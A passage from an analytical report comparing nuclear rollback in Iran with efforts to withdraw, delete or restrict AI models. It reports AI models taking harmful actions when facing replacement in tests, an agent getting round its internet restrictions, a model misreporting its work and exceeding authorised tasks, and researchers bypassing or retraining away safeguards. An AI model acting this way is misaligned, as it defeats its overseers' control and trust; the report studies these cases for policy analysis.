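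### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American forces attacked the country's three main nuclear sites. Natanz had the largest enrichment plant, and Fordow had a smaller one inside a mountain. Isfahan produced the gas that centrifuges process, and Iran stored much of its highly enriched uranium in tunnels there. By the IAEA's count, the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, as well as the unfinished heavy-water reactor. They did not affect thirteen others, including the Tehran research reactor and the Bushehr power station.

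On 12 June, the day before the first bombs fell, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but had to cancel. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. Fox News quoted the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as telling reporters in March 2026 that "we know where it is", but the agency has said in written reports before and since that it does not know the exact location. Grossi may have meant only that the plant is in the tunnel complex.

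Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September it agreed in Cairo to a procedure for inspections, but it formally cancelled that agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution critical of Iran. Inspectors visited nearly all the undamaged facilities at least once that autumn and winter, but none of the damaged ones.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz in early March and, later that month, severe damage to a heavy water plant. In June the two sides reached an initial agreement to end the war. WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that American officials said it would require Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. The agreement did not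 end the conflict. In early December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, American ships were blockading Iran's ports, Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump said that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense".

### Competing damage assessments

Trump immediately announced that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A first assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, leaked within days, estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon then put the delay at one to two years. On 18 March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that American intelligence agencies also judged that the strikes had obliterated the programme. In written testimony she added that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability and that earth and cement blocked the entrances to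 the bombed underground sites.

Grossi gave a different picture the next day in an interview described in CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*. He agreed that the attacks had "really rolled back the program considerably" and that the 2025 strikes had been "quite effective", but said a lot had survived, including the uranium and some facilities and equipment. He was also "very skeptical" of estimates in days or months.

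Gabbard and Grossi disagreed less than their statements suggest. Neither had seen serious rebuilding before the new war began. Gabbard's testimony was mainly about Iran's ability to enrich uranium, which depends on working plants, while Grossi also considered Iran's nuclear material and personnel. A blocked entrance does not prove that the bombs destroyed what is behind it. Iran may have closed some entrances itself, since earth and cement would protect whatever is inside.

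Three months of war seem to have changed little. In June 2026 Shafaq News, relaying Reuters, reported no major change in the IAEA's overall assessment. On 27 October Grossi told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

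This evidence is good for the damaged sites but much weaker for anywhere else, because the agency was relying largely on satellite images. The IAEA's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), had recorded activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose the agency could not confirm. Grossi's October statement presumably means that the agency never found signs of repair, but he could not have ruled out work inside the tunnels at Isfahan.

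### What 440.9 kilograms means for rebuilding

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to that level.

The agency calls 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form a "significant quantity". The figure allows for manufacturing losses, but it is a guideline for inspectors, and a skilled team might need less and a beginner more. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Further enrichment would leave some of the uranium-235 in the waste, so this is consistent with the ten weapons that The Express Tribune (2026) attributes to the agency's calculations.

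The enrichment already done on this uranium matters more than its weight for how quickly Iran could reconstitute its programme. Taking one weapon's worth from 60 to 90 per cent needs fewer than 100 SWU, compared with 5,000 starting from natural uranium. An IR-6, one of Iran's advanced centrifuges, does about 5 SWU a year by a common outside estimate. At that rate, a single cascade of 174 could finish the uranium for a first weapon in about a month and for all ten in about a year.

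Iraq would have needed thousands of centrifuges even with Obeidi's blueprints. Iran would need only a couple of hundred, because the machines wrecked in the bombing had already done most of the work of enriching its uranium. That many centrifuges would fit in a small building, and Iran may already have them in storage.

An actual attempt would take longer. Iran would first have to dig out the cylinders, if they are still underground, and set up a cascade in secret. Then it would have to turn the gas into metal, cast and machine it, and build the rest of the device. In June 2025 Israeli strikes hit a facility under construction at Isfahan for making enriched uranium metal, though a single weapon needs only a small workshop. Iraq's difficulties with casting suggest that this step can go badly. Iran's weapon designers had not finished their work when it stopped in 2003, and nobody outside Iran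 knows how much of the rest they did later.

Outsiders also do not know where the uranium is. In March 2026 Grossi assumed that most of it was still at Isfahan, with smaller amounts at Natanz. He told CBS News that it would be very hard for American troops to remove it. But the IAEA had reported regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance at Isfahan in February, and the containers are fairly easy to move. By 18 November Grossi was saying only that the agency could not tell where the material was or what had happened to it, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación para poder verificar si su programa* (2026).

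An agreement could therefore still gain the most time by dealing with the enriched uranium. If Iran diluted its 60 per cent uranium to the old limit of 3.67 per cent, it would need roughly ten to twenty times as much enrichment work for a first weapon as it does now. Removing it from the country would gain even more time, but the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled that out, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

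### Whether bombing can remove know-how

Grossi said force could not end the programme because it was "very vast", a network of buildings, expertise and infrastructure built up over decades, and because Iran had the knowledge and the "industrial ability" to restore it. Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026) reports that Iran's delegation likewise told the IAEA's board in September that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities. Iran has an interest in making further attacks look pointless. Grossi's interest is less direct, but he has long argued for negotiation and inspections, and his agency would carry out the inspections.

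His point about industry is the stronger of the two. A centrifuge plant is a large target that satellites can see, but the parts come from workshops with ordinary machine tools, which Iran could move or replace. Inspectors lost access to these workshops more than four years before the first strikes.

Earlier attacks give some idea of how quickly Iran could recover. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. An explosion in July 2020 wrecked a hall where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Another in April 2021 cut the power at Natanz and damaged many machines, but Iran began enriching to 60 per cent a few days later.

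Those attacks did limited damage to an industry that was otherwise working. In 2026 every known enrichment plant is badly damaged or closed, sanctions and a blockade restrict imports, and engineers who return to a known site risk being bombed. So the earlier recoveries show that Iran's people could rebuild, but they probably don't show how long rebuilding would take now.

Know-how can also fade, but by December 2026 Iran had been without a known working plant for only about eighteen months, compared with more than a decade for the makers of Fogbank. Iran's staff also started with more skill than Iraq's, because they had run thousands of centrifuges for nearly twenty years. If the plants stayed closed until the 2040s, Iran might resemble Iraq in 2002, but for now it has probably lost much less skill than equipment.

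### Killing the scientists

Israel also tried to remove Iran's nuclear knowledge by killing scientists. Its attacks in June 2025 killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, according to reports that Agahi cites. Among them was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010 and later led Iran's atomic energy organisation. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, argued that killing senior scientists would significantly damage Iran's ability to rebuild. Experts replied that Iran had others who could carry on, though replacing the most experienced would take time.

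Both could be right, because enrichment and warhead design need different groups of people. Thousands of Iranians have worked on enrichment, so 14 deaths can hardly change what they know collectively. Warhead design depends on far fewer people, even in the United States. Iran's group of designers must be smaller and less practised than the American one, and its oldest members learned their trade before 2003. Killing several of them at once could remove skills that the stolen archive, or Iran's own copies of it, would not restore. But nobody has shown publicly that Iran cannot replace the skills of those who died.

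Fakhrizadeh's death is the usual evidence against Zarka's argument. He was shot dead near Tehran in November 2020. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, install more advanced centrifuges and reduce inspections unless other countries eased sanctions. Iran went on to produce more enriched uranium than ever before, and to enrich it to higher levels.

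This is weaker evidence than it looks. Fakhrizadeh ran weapons research and did not manage the centrifuges, so his death was unlikely to slow enrichment. It is unknown whether it slowed work on a warhead, because Iran says there was no such work. Iran had also been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, so part of the expansion would probably have happened anyway. The case is more useful as evidence about motive, because Iranian politicians used his death as a reason to speed up the programme.

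Killing scientists also rules out gentler approaches, such as paying them to do civilian work. The United States could do this with Soviet scientists only because their governments allowed it, and Iran is unlikely to give foreigners a list of its surviving specialists.

### Ability and decision

Iran had not visibly rebuilt anything by the end of October 2026, sixteen months after the first strikes. It is tempting to take this as proof that the bombing worked, but at least four explanations fit the evidence:

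- Iran cannot rebuild, because it has lost too many machines or people or cannot import what it needs.
- It could rebuild but is waiting, because satellites would see the work and Israel or the United States would bomb it again.
- Its leaders have decided, at least for now, that enrichment is not worth the cost.
- It is rebuilding somewhere that nobody has looked.

The second explanation seems the most likely for the known sites. Israel was considering new strikes in late November, according to CBS News, and it would make little sense for any government to pour money into a plant that might be bombed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the country is no longer enriching, but nobody can check this. If the second explanation is right, the threat of another attack is holding the programme back as much as the damage is, and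 that restraint would end if the threat went away.

Analysts who see no construction in Iran could wrongly infer that it has lost the ability to enrich uranium, the opposite of the American mistake over Iraq in 2002. Each attack has reduced what Iran can do in the short term but may also have strengthened the argument inside the country for having a bomb. Some Iranian politicians want to leave the NPT, which Grossi said "would not be a wise decision". If Iran left, it would no longer have a treaty obligation to account for its uranium.

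Inspections would help to distinguish the four explanations, but in November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors could not return until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, quotes him as suspecting that the IAEA wanted to see the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons had worked. He has some reason to suspect this, since a report on which machines had survived would be useful to anyone planning another raid. But refusing access also leaves Israel and the United States to plan for the worst.

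In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Two months later the agency reported it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, roughly the time one good cascade would need to enrich it further. By December inspectors had not been able to check the stock for almost eighteen months.

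## AI models whose weights have been released

Inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, but the stockpile cannot grow while the enrichment plants are closed. AI models are harder to contain because anyone who has the file of weights can copy it within hours, at almost no cost and without the developer knowing. Some developers publish that file.

### What the file contains

A computer works out each word of an answer by combining a model's weights with the user's input, layer by layer. A file of 65 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 130 gigabytes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open models at about one terabyte. A file of that size fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

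To use the file, someone needs free software and enough chips to hold the weights in memory. Eight high-end data-centre chips have just enough memory for a terabyte, and cloud companies rent out eight-chip servers by the hour. Users can also shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, which lowers its quality somewhat but lets it run on cheaper machines.

Training takes far more hardware than this. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI, writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The weights preserve the result of that computing, much as Iran's 60 per cent uranium preserves the work of centrifuges that no longer exist, but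 unlike the uranium they need no further processing.

A few chips can serve only a limited number of people at once, and a company with millions of users needs large data centres. A chip shortage would therefore limit how many people could use a released model long before it stopped everyone from using one.

Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so specialists prefer "open-weight" to "open source", which traditionally implies that outsiders can see how something was made. Someone who downloads the weights can adapt the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. Dismantling in South Africa and Iraq removed the products but left the know-how, whereas releasing weights spreads the product without the know-how needed to make it.

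### The leak of LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the models beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence, and it approved applications case by case.

A week later somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get from several such links, and that one user had asked Meta, on the company's GitHub page, to add one.

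Users also uploaded the weights to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Meta responded with copyright claims. In one, quoted by Vice, Meta called a user's copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Vice reported that the copy was offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

GitHub (2023) applied another of Meta's claims, dated 20 March, much more widely. It covered a network of 403 repositories, the original and its copies, because the network was so large and Meta alleged that most of the copies infringed its rights equally. On 31 March the owner of llama-dl, a repository Meta had also targeted, formally disputed the claim against it. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the claimant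 goes to court. Meta could not have been certain of winning, since lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights produced by a computation rather than a person.

Sites that received the claims removed their copies, but others remained on BitTorrent and private computers. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest LLaMA model on laptops. In July Meta published its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which left little reason to try to remove the old copies.

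Barnett thinks that if a developer shares weights with a limited group, the authorities might still be able to stop them spreading, although they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after Meta shared them with a limited group. Meta could rely only on copyright law. A government that treated the weights as a state secret could have threatened people with much harsher consequences than the removal of a web page, but it would have had to act within days and in several countries at once.

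### DeepSeek R1 and its descendants

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues judge that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, on a number of tests. DeepSeek itself published the weights, under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell the model.

R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 700 gigabytes. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for about two months to train R1's base model. A single server with eight newer chips can run R1.

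DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's ability. The smallest can run on a laptop. Within about a week, Delangue counted more than 500 models on Hugging Face derived from R1, and users had downloaded them about 2.5 million times in total. Many were probably just compressed copies, but others changed how the model behaved. In February the American search company Perplexity released a version that answered questions on which R1 had kept to Chinese government positions.

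Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how releasing a model's weights affects safety testing. The developer tests one version of the model before release. Other people then retrain it, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to software tools, and upload the results for others to change again. Users can learn little about these later versions from the original tests, and the developer cannot monitor or correct them.

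A government that wanted to recall R1 would therefore have to find every copy of the original and decide which models derived from it to recall as well. DeepSeek built the smaller models from other companies' open models, so they contain none of R1's weights and would still work if every copy of R1 were deleted.

### No recall, and a shrinking lead

Bengio and colleagues write that once weights are public there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The first edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), made the same point a year earlier and added that developers cannot ensure that every copy receives safety updates. Barnett rates developments by how easily governments could reverse them, and puts the release of a catastrophically dangerous model in the "almost impossible" group. The LLaMA case fits these assessments.

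Permanence also benefits users. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep patients' data there, and the developer cannot withdraw or change the model without the hospital's consent. Researchers can repeat one another's experiments on the same weights years later.

How much it matters that a released model cannot be recalled depends on what the model can do. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would let people keep running existing models, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. He worries that a future model might be, and that nobody would know until after its release.

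Open models have stayed fairly close behind closed ones. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that they lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Using a later Epoch index that combines 39 benchmarks, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at about a year or somewhat less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it at "only several months", citing a 2025 estimate.

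The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and an average can hide much smaller gaps on particular tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, a leading closed model from the same company. The best models came within five points of an estimate of expert performance. A written test cannot measure everything a laboratory worker knows. But to the extent that models can give advice that once came only from experienced colleagues, released weights can preserve some of the knowledge that used to be lost when experts retired.

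The lag between closed and open models is roughly how long a government would have in which to roll back a capability after it first appeared in a closed model. After that, the capability could also be in released weights that nobody can recall. On present estimates, the lag is a year at most.

The closest earlier case is the argument over the last stocks of smallpox virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and two laboratories, one American and one Russian, kept the remaining official stocks. WHO's advisers recommended destroying them once scientists had recorded the virus's genome, since the sequence would preserve much of its scientific value. Scientists published complete sequences in the early 1990s, but governments kept postponing the destruction, and in 2002 they agreed to keep the stocks for the time being for research on vaccines and drugs.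 Supporters of destruction feared an accident or a theft. Opponents doubted that the official stocks were the only ones, and in 2014 American government staff found forgotten vials in a storeroom. WHO advisers have since concluded that destroying the stocks could no longer rule out the return of the virus, because advances in synthetic biology might allow someone to recreate it from the published sequence. That would still take rare skill and a specialised laboratory, whereas using a model's downloaded weights takes much less skill and equipment.

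### What could still be undone

Sites such as Hugging Face can delist a model. Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual misusers but not motivated ones, who can find the file elsewhere or may already have it. Delisting also works only if nobody uploads the model again. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from its Hugging Face page. Volunteers uploaded a copy to the same site, where it remained available. Hugging Face could have removed the copy too, as GitHub removed 403 repositories at once, but it had no legal or policy reason to.

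In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) nevertheless regard the companies that host models as one of the main remaining points of control. These companies could check who their users are and watch for dangerous versions of the models. These measures would work best for the largest models, which most people cannot run at home and have to use through a hosting company.

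Legal restrictions mainly constrain organisations that have something to lose by breaking them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes allegations of Chinese military use. News reports in 2024 described researchers linked to the Chinese army building a tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and the model outdated. A company would struggle to enforce a licence in court against a foreign army's researchers. Tse and colleagues add that people who upload modified models often leave out the original restrictions, so later users may not know about them.

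Governments have had more success restricting AI services than model files. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek's chatbot to be blocked, South Korea's suspended new downloads of the app, and several governments barred it from official devices. These measures applied to the app, which sent users' data to the company, but not to the weights. Microsoft and Amazon were meanwhile offering DeepSeek's R1 model from their own data centres. A ban on the weights would probably have made large companies drop the model, but enforcing it against individuals would have meant searching private computers.

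Most people cannot afford the hardware that the largest models need, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they also note that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for people who could not have made it themselves. Distillation and compression can then make much of the model's ability available on cheaper machines. In 2025 Epoch estimated that the best models able to run on a single gaming graphics card were about as capable as the best models of any kind had been 6 to 12 months earlier.

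Released models also become outdated as better ones appear, and few people would now choose the original LLaMA for serious work. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

But released models age only relative to newer ones. Weights don't decay as an engineer's skills do, so a model that could help with a dangerous task in 2025 will give the same help in 2035. Whether that help is still useful will depend on what defenders have done in the meantime. If governments halted the development of better models, the best ones already released would remain the best available to anyone.

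### Removing a capability from the weights

If released weights cannot be recalled, developers might at least try to remove a dangerous capability before publishing them. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model further so that it can no longer answer questions on a chosen subject but keeps its other abilities. Unlearning often appears to succeed on ordinary tests.

Training a model again can restore knowledge that had been suppressed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who include researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, review several methods designed to prevent this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They find that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid the methods. Tse and colleagues report that leading methods have failed after training on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject.

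This is probably because such methods mostly change how the model uses its knowledge and leave the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study which found that this kind of training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Training a model from scratch involves billions of words and spreads facts about a subject over a huge number of weights, so a brief correction may not erase them. Later training on almost anything can then disturb the correction, so the model regains the knowledge much faster than a model without it could learn it.

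A released model whose safeguards can be undone by further training would be like a mildly disabled nuclear plant, such as the one at Yongbyon, which looks closed but which its owner can restart far sooner than it could build a new one. An ordinary business could undo the safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking, the strongest existing safeguard, quickly stopped working.

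### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological threats in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words). They used all the text for some models and first removed documents related to biological threats for the others.

In the filter's first stage, a program searched every document for terms taken from a large collection of scientific papers on sensitive biology. More than 90 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, assessed whether the remaining documents were a real concern. The strictest version of the filter skipped this stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8 per cent of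 the total. Running the small language model used less than 1 per cent of the computing that training did.

To measure the result, they used a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to dangerous work. They had to fix the test first, because always choosing the longest answer got 46 per cent of the questions right. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and in a second version they scored each possible answer separately so that a model could not compare them.

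On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice version. Neither method had much effect on general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models still did badly on the test after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. By the researchers' comparison, filtering was more than ten times as resistant to such training as earlier methods. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, presumably because the models had no hidden knowledge to restore.

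The models were about a hundredth the size of R1. The researchers did not try to make them competitive, and stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on the original test. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it was allowed to learn. The heaviest attempt to teach the filtered models those facts took about 17 hours on two chips, so a wealthy group could go much further.

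Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences held when the researchers both supplied information and trained the models further. The researchers point out that someone able to find such a passage may not need the model much. That argument is fair for a simple fact, but weaker for a long task in which the model has to combine many sources.

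They also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This often raised the models' scores on the test instead of lowering them. Filtering also will not suit every danger. Text about attacking computers overlaps heavily with text about ordinary programming, and Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not established which training texts produce which abilities.

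Filtering training data prevents a model from gaining a capability but doesn't remove one it already has, so it is not rollback. It can make the next release safer, but it does not replace the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded. Developers therefore have to make their decisions before they release a model's weights.

Some developers now test how harmful an ill-intentioned user could make a model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained versions of them for harmful uses and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. OpenAI made this judgement itself, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that nobody yet knows how to estimate rigorously a model's worst behaviour after tampering. Developers also tend to compare a new model with those already available. Bengio and colleagues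 warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, can together add a large risk.

The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more gradually in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published them, it could still have withheld the model.

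## AI models withdrawn or deleted by their developers

Unlike Z.AI, most of the leading American companies never publish the weights of their best models. Customers use the models in an app or through an API, a connection that lets other firms' software use the model. Their requests go to the company's computers, which send back only the answers, so the company can cut everyone off within minutes.

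Cutting off users' access to a model doesn't delete it. Developers use words such as "retire" and "suspend" for several different acts, and only deleting the weights destroys anything.

| Act | Example | What stopped | What remained | Time to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending public access | OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026 | Use in ChatGPT | The weights, and access through the API | Days, the first time |
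| Suspending use, including inside the company | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Use by all customers and some staff | The weights | 19 days |
| Shelving a release | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The public launch | At least the base model | A successor came out seven weeks later |
| Deleting the weights | Everalbum's face recognition models, 2021 | The models themselves | Engineers, methods, other data | As long as retraining takes |

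### Retired models

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested so strongly that the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. Some had become attached to GPT-4o's people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's second retirement, it explained that subscribers had also wanted more time to move creative work to a newer model.

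That retirement took effect on 13 February 2026. By then OpenAI had adjusted its newer models to suit these users, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people. Other firms could go on using GPT-4o through the API, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

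The users who protested in 2025 had a more capable replacement available. A government that withdrew a model and offered nothing better would probably meet more resistance.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to offer old models again and to let researchers study them. Storing the weights costs little, whereas the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in line with their number.

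Anthropic also gives a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that a less final retirement will make such actions less likely. It adds, more speculatively, that models might have interests of their own.

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks Anthropic should break its promise to keep model weights if a future model proves dangerously good at designing biological weapons or attacking computers. In his view, the company would then need to shut the model down fast, and keeping the weights could be reckless because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. The published commitment makes no exception for dangerous models, but it is voluntary, so the company could add one.

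A retired model may still be in use. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers can still choose it, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

### Suspended and shelved models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. The controls also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

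Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what prompted the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, the suspension denied customers an ability they could easily get elsewhere.

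The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day. Anthropic had put a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, in front of the same model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The capability stayed in the model's weights throughout.

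OpenAI also paused some of its own work in 2026, which delayed new capabilities but did not remove any. That summer it held back some large training runs for future versions of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, until it had tightened security around them. It restarted the largest on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training again after an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, got round its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as saying that it had also stopped evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access.

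On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In other respects it improved on its predecessor.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 but hopes to build future models on the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. A base model comes from the first stage of training, which gives it general knowledge. Later stages do more to determine how it behaves, so a developer can discard a badly behaved model and keep the base. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. That is very little time to train and test a model of this size from scratch,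 so OpenAI probably reused much of its earlier work.

Keeping a withdrawn model's weights is like storing the pits of a dismantled warhead, except that the company can restore the model in minutes if it still has software and chips that can run it.

### The FTC's deletion orders

The best-documented cases of compulsory deletion come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Since 2019 the FTC has required several companies to destroy both the data they obtained improperly and the models trained on it, because a company that deleted only the data could keep profiting from the model.

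| Company | Announced | What it did, according to the FTC | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | 2019 | Collected Facebook users' data by deception | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from them |
| Everalbum, maker of a photo storage app | 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and models trained on users' photos |
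| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent | The data, and any models or algorithms built with them |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Used face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | The images, and any models or algorithms developed from them |

The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days from the final order to destroy the models, and required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff. It did not require anyone to search the company's servers for remaining copies, so the main evidence of deletion was the company's sworn statement.

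This was probably enough for the FTC's aim of stopping companies from profiting by breaking the law. A company would gain little by hiding an old face recognition model, and its managers could go to prison for lying about it. Everalbum had already replaced its model. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had released a new one in September 2020 that used none of the app users' data. Its engineers still knew how to build such systems and needed only different photographs.

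Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. The FTC evidently thought copies might have left the company, but it could do little about copies Rite Aid didn't know about.

### Proving that a model is gone

A sworn statement would not satisfy a rival government that wanted proof a dangerous model no longer existed. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and attributes much of the difficulty to how developers train large models.

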